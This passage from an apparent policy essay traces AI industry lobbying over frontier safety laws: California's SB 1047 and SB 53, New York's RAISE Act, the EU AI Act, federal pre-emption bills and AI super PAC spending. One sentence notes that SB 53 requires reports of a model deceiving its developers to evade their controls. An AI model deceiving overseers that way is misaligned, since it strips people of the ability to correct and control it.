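Other objections were better founded. The March version required a developer to be able to shut down every copy of its model. A company can do that if the model runs only on its own servers, but not once it has let the public download the model. Mozilla and EleutherAI, both non-profits, joined the company Hugging Face in warning about the bill's effects on open-source AI. The two non-profits had little to gain from weak safety rules. Many academics feared losing open models, which they study because universities cannot afford to train their own.

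Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would harm American innovation. She also ran World Labs, an AI startup that had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024), so she was not a disinterested academic, though her objections could still be right.

By June 2024, California's SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and developers only had to be able to shut down copies they controlled. Legislators had also strengthened the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed removing an exemption for models that developers had judged safe and requiring outside audits from 2028. The committee noted that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

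In July, Anthropic (2024) sent legislators a seven-page letter offering to support the bill if they changed it. Anthropic wanted companies to write their own safety plans. Before any harm occurred, the state would be able to punish a company only for lacking a plan, not following it, lying about it or creating an imminent danger. If a catastrophe happened, a company whose poor plan had contributed to it would share legal liability. Anthropic argued that safety plans were still "wet clay" and that detailed rules could lock the industry into bad methods. It reported that it had found many ambiguities when it first applied its own policy to a product.

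Wiener accepted many of these suggestions in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, who then worked for one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. The amendments dropped a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division, removed the penalty of perjury for false statements, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American injury law. Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model would have no duties as a developer.

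The same amendments required developers to publish their safety plans and moved the start of audits from 2028 to 2026. But developers would no longer need a certificate from an audit before release. The auditor would write a report, and the developer could ignore its recommendations.

Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and what Anthropic had requested, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, had supported the bill since the spring. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Elon Musk cautiously supported it, while Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) reports that startups and the startup investor Y Combinator had also attacked it. Democrats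 on the science committee of the US House of Representatives acknowledged the amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He then asked Fei-Fei Li and other experts to advise on a replacement.

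### SB 53

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed many of the experts' recommendations. They wanted companies to disclose more about their safety practices, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The table compares two versions of SB 1047, the March 2024 version and the text in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), with the version of SB 53 that Newsom signed in September 2025. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the signed law.

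| Clause | SB 1047 in March 2024 | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations, or performing as well | Models above 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Main duty | Rule out dangerous abilities or take set precautions | Take reasonable care to prevent disasters | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
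| Dangerous models | No training or release | No release | No ban |
| Outside audits | As appropriate | Yearly from 2026 | None required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest fine | 10% of development cost, then 30% | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
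| Cloud companies | Identify large customers and charge uniform prices | Identify large customers | No duties |

The highest fine for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million for a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train. The new maximum is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company subject to the main duties. A startup with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue is exempt from most of those duties, however powerful its model is.

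The definition of an incident also changed. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if the theft increased the risk of a disaster. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury, so a developer would not have to tell California that a foreign government had stolen a leading American model until someone was hurt as a result.

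But SB 53 has some advantages over the vetoed bill. California can fine a developer for lying about its safety practices or breaking its own framework, even if no one has been hurt yet. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must report a model that deceives them to evade their controls if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

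SB 53 gave Anthropic most of what it had requested in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline. The main omission was liability for a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Anthropic had warned in its August letter that if a law required only disclosure, companies could declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. SB 53 goes a little further by making companies follow the practices they declare, but it still lets them declare weak ones.

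Newsom's stated reasons for the veto do not explain why he signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models and takes no account of where people use them. The blogger Zvi doubted those reasons at the time of the veto and pointed to heavy lobbying. The experts' report may have changed Newsom's mind, but the lighter burden SB 53 places on developers seems a more likely explanation than a better way of choosing which models to cover.

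The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists unions, the University of California and many safety groups among the bill's supporters. Its opponents included TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which had both fought SB 1047. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained of vague risks and heavy paperwork. Its letter also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which the final version of the bill had dropped. The concessions did not win over the trade associations, but the leading developers were no longer united in opposition. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed SB 1047 in 2024, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and OpenAI did not oppose it.

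### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. Its sponsors were state senator Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, an assemblyman whom Leading the Future later opposed in a congressional race. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It required developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models to write and publish a safety plan and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

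Technology companies and their trade associations then turned to Governor Kathy Hochul. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it the following year, so an industry can still seek changes after both houses have passed it. Hochul reportedly proposed replacing almost all of the RAISE Act with California's wording. She signed the act in December 2025 after its sponsors agreed to a compromise, and the legislature passed the amendments in early 2026.

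The amended law uses California's revenue threshold of $500 million and drops the ban on releasing dangerous models. It also lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The original act would have taken effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, but the amended version takes effect in January 2027.

Bores and Gounardes kept the 72-hour deadline. They also gained an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, with some power to write further rules. California has no equivalent. The office could make New York's law stronger than California's in practice, if it has enough staff and uses its powers.

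### The European Union

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. In June 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted to make developers of these models identify and reduce foreseeable risks.

In 2022 OpenAI argued against carrying the regulatory burden itself, telling EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy went further and proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had lobbied against binding rules.

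They got only part of what they wanted. The final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. If a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, its developer must normally also assess risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source models are exempt from much of the documentation, but the most powerful ones must still meet the safety duties.

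The Act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2024 and 2025. Signing is voluntary but gives developers a simple way to show that they are obeying the law. Birhane and colleagues cite research finding that the drafters diluted the code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. The parts on catastrophic risk were weakened less. The final version, published in July 2025, calls for developers of the most powerful models to assess risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, and often to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

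That month the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause important parts of the Act for two years. The duties for general-purpose models nevertheless began in August 2025. In November the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws, which would delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses, partly because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies needed to comply. The Commission also wanted to replace companies' duty to train their staff in AI with a duty on governments to encourage such training.

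In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay most high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027. They delayed the rules for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028. The omnibus kept the main duties on developers of general-purpose models, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine those developers. In Europe, therefore, the industry has won more on the rules for uses of AI than on the rules for the models themselves.

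### Which changes were capture

The table applies the first half of the test for weakening capture, harm to the public, to some of the best-documented requests.

| What was asked | Who sought it | What happened | Effect on protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to shut down copies outside the developer's control | Open-source developers | Granted in SB 1047 and absent from SB 53 | Fixed a flaw |
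| No uniform prices for models and computing | Anthropic, startups and larger companies | Granted in SB 1047 and absent from SB 53 | Little loss of safety, some loss for competition |
| No Frontier Model Division | Anthropic and others | Granted in SB 1047 and absent from SB 53 | Saved money but lost expert oversight |
| 15 days to report incidents | Anthropic | Refused in SB 1047, enacted in SB 53 | Slower warning |
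| California's text in place of the RAISE Act | Governor Hochul, under industry pressure | Mostly enacted | Lost the release ban and large fines |
| Codes of conduct in place of duties on general-purpose models | France, Germany and Italy, with Mistral lobbying | Refused in the AI Act | None lost |
| A two-year pause in the AI Act | More than 40 European companies | Agreed for high-risk uses only, for 12 to 16 months | Lost for that period |

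A concession fixes a flaw if the original clause required something impossible, or burdened people who posed no serious risk. For example, the $10 million threshold for adapting a model made it clear that small developers would have no duties under SB 1047, and left the companies that trained the largest models fully covered.

Without the limit on fines in SB 1047, companies might have faced large fines for honest mistakes before any harm occurred, as Anthropic feared. But a safety rule is most useful before a disaster, and a fine afterwards deters a company less if the disaster would bankrupt it anyway. A better compromise would have kept fines for reckless conduct even if no one had been hurt yet.

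The strongest candidate for capture in both states is the loss of the ban on releasing dangerous models. The ban applied only to unreasonable risks of disaster, so a careful developer had little to fear from it, and companies lobbied hard against the bills that contained it. It is harder to show that lobbying caused the loss, because Newsom's experts recommended transparency and Hochul may have wanted a law that matched California's for its own sake. If this was capture, it was the weak kind that Carpenter and Moss describe, because both states still have useful laws.

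It is also unclear who wanted SB 53 to exclude most thefts of model weights. The change removes protection, but it could be a drafting mistake, since there is no evidence that a company asked for it.

### The case for SB 53

Many supporters of SB 53 thought it was a better law than SB 1047 on its merits. Nobody yet knows which safety methods work best, so a legislature that prescribes them may choose badly, while published frameworks and incident reports can show which methods fail. Anthropic had also warned in August 2024 that people might come to associate safety rules with "burdensome or illogical rules", and faulted SB 1047's backers for noticing this danger too late. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

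Supporters of SB 53 told legislators that its requirements were minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily. A law that only repeats current practice does not make anyone safer today. SB 53 does not stop a company from abandoning its promises, but it makes doing so quietly harder, because the company must publish any major change to its framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

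Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on what else could have passed. Suppose a strict bill has a 20 per cent chance of becoming law and a disclosure bill has a 90 per cent chance. The disclosure bill is then the better choice if it would give more than about 22 per cent as much protection as the strict one. SB 53 could plausibly meet that standard, especially if its reports lead to stronger rules later. OpenAI has since asked California to add to the law.

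That calculation treats each bill separately, but SB 53 also affected legislation in New York. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill when California enacted SB 53, and Governor Hochul used the weaker California law as her model for rewriting the New York bill.

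## How industry moves the decision to another level of government

California and New York now require roughly the same of frontier developers, but any other state can require more. Illinois has already passed a law that requires outside audits, which California's does not. An industry that dislikes this can fight every bill in every state, or it can ask Congress for pre-emption, in which a higher level of government cancels or forbids rules made at a lower level.

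### Why an industry wants one large fight

Suppose each of the 50 states independently has a 10 per cent chance of passing a strict AI safety law this year. The chance that all 50 bills fail is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one per cent. A developer that trains one model for the whole country cannot easily train another for a single state, so one strict law in a large state may determine what it does everywhere. The industry therefore has to pay for lobbyists in every capital and defeat all 50 bills to stop campaigners, who need only one to pass.

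To get pre-emption, however, the industry has to get Congress to pass a bill, whereas in the states it only has to stop bills. Baumgartner and colleagues found that rich groups are much better at keeping existing policy than at changing it, so the industry gives up an advantage by going to Congress. It also risks ending up with a strict national rule.

### Floors and ceilings

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can pre-empt state laws expressly, by stating in a statute which ones it overrides. Courts can also find implied pre-emption if nobody could obey both laws, if the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do, or if federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law. A president cannot pre-empt state law by order alone, and a federal agency can pre-empt it only with powers Congress gave the agency.

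A federal floor, such as the federal minimum wage, lets states set stricter rules, while a federal ceiling does not. If Congress adopted California's 15-day deadline for incident reports as a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but under a ceiling it would have to allow 15 days.

A ceiling can improve safety, since a strict national rule could protect people better than a few weak state laws. The worst case for campaigners is a ceiling that blocks state laws without setting a federal rule in their place.

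### The tobacco precedent

In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission issued a rule requiring cigarette packs and advertisements to warn of death from cancer and other diseases. The cigarette companies went to Congress, which in 1965 passed a labelling law that replaced the rule with a milder warning, on packs only, that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The law also barred states from requiring any other health statement on packs or in advertisements. Congress widened this pre-emption of state law in 1969, and cigarette companies later used it in court against smokers who said they had not been properly warned. The states regained some of their power over cigarette advertising in 2009.

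From the 1970s, campaigners also asked cities and counties to restrict smoking in workplaces and restaurants. In 1995, Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist, said, "We could never win at the local level". He explained that the campaigners were local people who might live next door to the mayor. Professional lobbyists had the advantage in state capitals.

The tobacco industry backed state laws that placed few requirements on restaurants and employers and barred cities from passing stricter rules. A legislator could vote for such a bill and tell voters it was a health measure. Florida passed one of the first of these laws in 1985. By the end of 1998, 30 states had pre-empted local rules on smoking in public places, sales to minors or tobacco marketing.

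This did not always work. In 1994 Philip Morris sponsored a California ballot measure that would have replaced strict local smoking rules with a weaker state law. Opponents publicised that the company was paying for it, and about 70 per cent of voters rejected it.

States were slow to repeal these laws. In 2000 the federal government set a goal of eliminating them by 2010. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 19 states that still blocked local smoking rules for workplaces or restaurants at the end of 2004, and 12 at the end of 2009, almost 25 years after Florida's law. Florida was among the 12, although its voters had imposed a strict statewide smoking ban in 2002. Campaigners there could still win strong rules despite pre-emption, but only at the state level.

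### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill by one vote. One clause would bar states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. Bullock, a legal researcher who works mainly on catastrophic risks from AI, describes the clause in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) as replacing those laws with "essentially nothing".

Technology trade groups supported the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version and then abandoned it. Tennessee law protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, and Blackburn said Congress should not block state laws before passing its own protections. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

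That margin exaggerates the opposition. Once the clause was certain to fail, its supporters had no reason to go on record for it, and even Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort, voted to remove it. Nor did Blackburn object to pre-emption in principle. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes a draft she released in March 2026 that would override at least some state AI laws in return for a national standard.

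By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill, but the final bill did not include it.

### The December 2025 order

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money left over from a federal broadband programme.

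Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports the main legal objection. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Neither the task force nor the commission's theory had led to a court ruling by late November.

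The pressure may still have worked in Colorado. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the state's 2024 law, which aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law that mainly requires giving people notice. Butler's group said the change removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were not the only cause. Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already delayed it.

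The White House also intervened in Utah, where the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia had proposed a frontier AI bill called the AI Transparency Act. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the state senate after a letter from the administration. Defying the White House did not end Fiefia's career, as he then unseated a state senator, but one race is little evidence of what voters think of AI.

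Other states continued to regulate AI. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that six months after the order, states were regulating AI more than before, though with narrower bills. In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, opposed a broad AI bill in committee and then asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it. Lamont signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

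### What Congress offered in exchange

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat who would support pre-emption. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, saying the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had persuaded her.

In June they released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, adds that every large frontier developer would have to hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,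 a small federal office whose budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year. In exchange, states would be barred for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and named only two other laws, both Californian, that it would override in whole or in part. Bullock thinks courts would read it much more broadly. No existing pre-emption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", but judges have usually interpreted similar wording by looking at a state law's effect rather than its text. The Supreme Court once struck down a California restriction on meat sales because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which the state had no power to do. A state law that requires companies to make chatbots safe for children might be struck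 down for the same reason if companies could comply only by changing how they train the model.

Safety groups opposed the draft at once. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned the current floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. He also co-founded Public First Action, which Anthropic helps fund, so the opposition to pre-emption has industry links too. The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Industry groups and unions also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

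Bullock concluded that the draft contained the best federal safety framework yet introduced, but that Congress should not pass it with such broad pre-emption.

In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce laws that do not target AI developers.

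The bill would fix two weaknesses in SB 53. The bill's definition of a safety incident includes any theft of model weights, even if no one is hurt. It also counts a developer as large if, over three years, it has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, which would cover some heavily funded startups that California exempts. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

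The FRONTIER Act would give developers relief from state rules and also limit how the executive branch can restrict their models. In June 2026 the administration had used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to one of its models, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. The Act would make its own emergency procedure, with deadlines and hearings, the only way for the executive branch to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

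Some of the bill's wording favours developers in less obvious ways. The pre-emption section has no three-year limit. It also protects anyone who builds an AI model, including companies too small to be subject to the main federal duties, so states could not fill that gap. Auditors would judge a model's risks acceptable if its expected benefits outweighed them. On a plain reading, a model expected to bring $20 billion of benefits could pass with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $10 billion.

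| Proposal | State rules it would block | What it offers in exchange | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI, for ten years | Nothing | The Senate removed it |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports, licensed auditors | Led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk | Similar duties, plus power to suspend a model | Referred to committee |
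| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | A federal minimum | Full text not yet released |

The Senate also began to offer more in exchange for pre-emption. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. In little more than a year, supporters of pre-emption had gone from offering nothing in return to offering a power stronger than any in California's or New York's law.

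### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would leave in force state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

That phrase leaves unclear how courts should compare state and federal laws. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 24 hours but no audits, while federal law allows 72 hours and requires audits. If courts compare the laws clause by clause, the 24-hour deadline stays in force, but if they compare them as a whole, the state law may count as less protective and be preempted. Congress would have to specify which comparison applies.

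A floor may also offer developers too little, because they would get a federal regulator but could still face 50 different sets of stricter rules. The July version did have a ceiling, but the Computer & Communications Industry Association was still not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising it.

President Trump can veto any bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, on the Cato Institute's website, that this should push Democrats towards light rules that the administration would accept. But Democrats can refuse to pass a federal ceiling on state rules. If neither side gives way, the states will go on legislating, which suits campaigners better than developers. Existing bills also expire with the old Congress in January, so their sponsors will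 have to reintroduce them.

### One national rule or many

The industry's first argument for pre-emption is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that (94 per cent) would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the association's assumptions about growth.

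Frontier safety laws account for little of this burden. Only three states have them, and Bullock describes their transparency rules as substantially identical. The argument about burden applies more strongly to laws that cover small companies. One of the two California laws that Trahan's office named requires developers of every size to publish a summary of their training data.

A second argument is that AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. When California sets rules for a model that the whole country uses, it in effect legislates for Texans, who cannot vote there. The courts may not prevent this. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Congress can override such state rules, and it is the only body in which all the affected voters have representatives.

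National security is the best reason for a federal law. A state cannot see classified intelligence about cyberattacks, and Bullock doubts that Illinois has the staff to supervise technical audits of companies in California. Illinois's law also lets developers choose and pay their auditors without detailed rules on conflicts of interest, so auditors will compete by being less demanding. These are good reasons to give a federal agency money and powers, but they do not show that states must stop regulating. The agency could do the same work under a federal law that sets minimum standards and lets states exceed them.

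Opponents of pre-emption reply that the country learns what works from the states, and the history of these bills supports them. New York and Illinois borrowed from California, Illinois added audits, and the Great American AI Act then copied some of California's text almost word for word. If the moratorium had passed in 2025, Congress would have had much less state legislation to draw on.

Their other objection is that pre-emption blocks future state laws as well as present ones. AI has changed so fast that states might want quite different rules by 2029, and Congress rarely revises its laws quickly, so a trade of three state transparency laws for a stronger federal one may not look good for long. The June draft's three-year limit partly answered this objection. Without such a limit, pre-emption can last a long time, as the tobacco labelling law shows.

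The first half of the test for weakening capture is harm to the public. The moratorium would have met it if even a few of the laws it blocked were worthwhile, because it put nothing in their place. It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act would meet it, because the Act might protect people better than the laws it displaced.

### Did state safety laws provoke the drive?

The first state laws on frontier safety cannot have provoked the moratorium, because the House passed it before either New York's or California's legislature had approved one. SB 1047 may have helped to provoke it, since eight months earlier that bill had needed only the governor's signature to become law. But the industry had other reasons to want a moratorium. States were considering hundreds of bills on deepfakes, chatbots and hiring, and the only state law that Trump's order singles out is Colorado's, which concerned discrimination.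 Technology companies had also been asking Congress to override state privacy laws since California passed one in 2018. They would probably have sought pre-emption of AI laws even if nobody had campaigned about catastrophic risk, though perhaps with less urgency.

The later safety laws affected what the companies had to offer. Supporters of pre-emption had little reason to propose federal audits and incident reports until states had their own. The Mythos announcement also mattered, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the laws.

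There is better evidence that the drive for pre-emption widened the coalition against it. The moratorium threatened every state law aimed at AI, so it gave attorneys general, Republican governors, musicians and child-safety groups a reason to side with people worried about AI catastrophe. The Federal Trade Commission's plan to restrict advertising to children had united its opponents in much the same way. In June 2026 more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to take pre-emption out of the Great American AI Act, according to AI Brief's *Trahan faces backlash over federal AI regulation draft* (2026), a summary of an Axios report.

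Many of these allies care about their own states' laws, not about frontier models. The FRONTIER Act's exceptions for child protection and for businesses that use AI look designed to satisfy them. Bullock expects that most safety groups would also support, or at least stop opposing, a bill that clearly replaced state laws on catastrophic risk with equivalent federal ones and left other state laws in place. Companies that ask for less pre-emption may therefore face a much smaller opposition than the one that defeated the moratorium.

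## How election spending is used to deter lawmakers

State legislators will decide how many AI laws to pass, and Congress will decide whether to override them. These lawmakers all face elections, so an industry can also pressure them through campaign spending. It can help friendly candidates win, or it can spend a very large sum against one prominent opponent so that other lawmakers decide that taking up AI regulation isn't worth the risk.

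### How one defeat can frighten many lawmakers

Suppose 50 legislators would like to sponsor a strict AI bill, and a super PAC has $10 million, enough to attack one of them. The attack would lower that member's chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. If all 50 sponsor the bill and the super PAC picks its target at random, each member's chance falls by an average of 0.4 points, which most would accept. If 49 hold back, the one who goes ahead faces the full 20-point drop. The threat is strongest when each member expects to be alone, so the super PAC gains most by attacking whoever goes first.

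Deterring lawmakers is much cheaper than fighting every opponent, which would cost $500 million in the example. If every member believes the threat, nobody sponsors the bill and the super PAC doesn't have to spend anything.

The advertisements in these campaigns seldom mention the industry's issue. Most voters don't choose a candidate based on the candidate's views on cryptocurrency or AI, so an advertisement about crime, corruption or loyalty to a party leader is more likely to move them. Other politicians learn from the news and spending reports who paid. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement, paid for by an AI industry group, that called Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress, a "MAGA warrior". Its closest reference to AI was a line about investing in technology to defeat China. Groups that favour AI regulation do the same, and News Times (2026) reports that both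 sides use committees with nondescript names and very generic scripts.

### Fairshake

The cryptocurrency industry showed in 2024 how election spending could deter lawmakers. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, got most of its money from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and from Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in crypto as well as AI.

In early 2024 Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California. Porter was an ally of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a leading critic of the industry, but had done little about cryptocurrency herself. The advertisements attacked her honesty about campaign donations and didn't mention crypto. Porter came third in the March primary, from which only the top two candidates advance. Fairshake's spending may not have decided the result,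 since Adam Schiff, the front-runner, had far more money than Porter and spent some of it on advertisements that helped a Republican take second place.

The larger target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate committee that handles crypto legislation. Molly White, who researches the technology industry's political spending, reports in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) that crypto groups spent $132.9 million across 67 seats in 2024, including $40.1 million on Brown's race. Brown lost by less than four points, and Fairshake claimed the credit. But Donald Trump won Ohio by about 11 points that year, so Brown did much better than his party's presidential candidate and might have lost even without the crypto spending.

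Fairshake also rewarded allies in both parties. It spent about $10 million each to help two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, win Senate seats. In June 2025 the Senate passed the GENIUS Act, a bill the industry wanted that regulates digital tokens tied to the dollar. Eighteen Democrats voted for it, including Slotkin, Gallego and Schiff. One would expect these votes if the spending had frightened or won over lawmakers, but some of the 18 may simply have thought that these tokens needed federal rules.

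The industry's record against its main targets was much worse in 2026.

| Target | Race | Crypto spending | Result for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katie Porter | California Senate primary, 2024 | About $10 million | Lost |
| Sherrod Brown | Ohio Senate, 2024 | $40.1 million | Lost |
| Juliana Stratton | Illinois Senate primary, 2026 | $10.3 million | Won |
| Sherrod Brown | Ohio Senate special election, 2026 | $64 million | Won |

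White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of them, and that Brown's return has reduced it. That is probably right, but a nervous lawmaker could also draw the opposite lesson, because Brown was already famous in Ohio and ran in a very good year for Democrats. A first-term House member might lose their seat after a much smaller attack, and would prefer not to provoke one.

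### Leading the Future and Meta's committees

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, closely follows Fairshake's model. Andreessen Horowitz is a main funder of both, and Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had been Fairshake's spokesman. The group says it will oppose policies that slow innovation or help China overtake the United States in AI, and will oppose politicians who support those policies. It wants one national set of rules for AI, which in practice means pre-empting state laws.

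The super PAC Leading the Future reported raising $50.3 million by the end of 2025, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million of that in equal shares. Other donors included the AI search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Leading the Future passes money to one super PAC that helps Democrats, Think Big, and another that helps Republicans, American Mission.

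Leading the Future also funds a non-profit, Build American AI. NOTUS explains that such a group can run advertisements about a candidate's record on AI without naming its donors, as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". This is one reason estimates of Leading the Future's size differ so much. Counting its affiliates and non-profit groups, the network said it raised $125 million in 2025, and the total had passed $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

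Meta funds its own super PACs and concentrates on the states. In August and September 2025 it announced one for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. KERA News' *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report, adds that Meta and Google both back another super PAC for California's legislative races. State races cost less than races for Congress. State legislators also wrote all the frontier safety laws now in force, so a committee that frightened a few dozen of them could affect AI policy more than one that elected a single U.S. senator.

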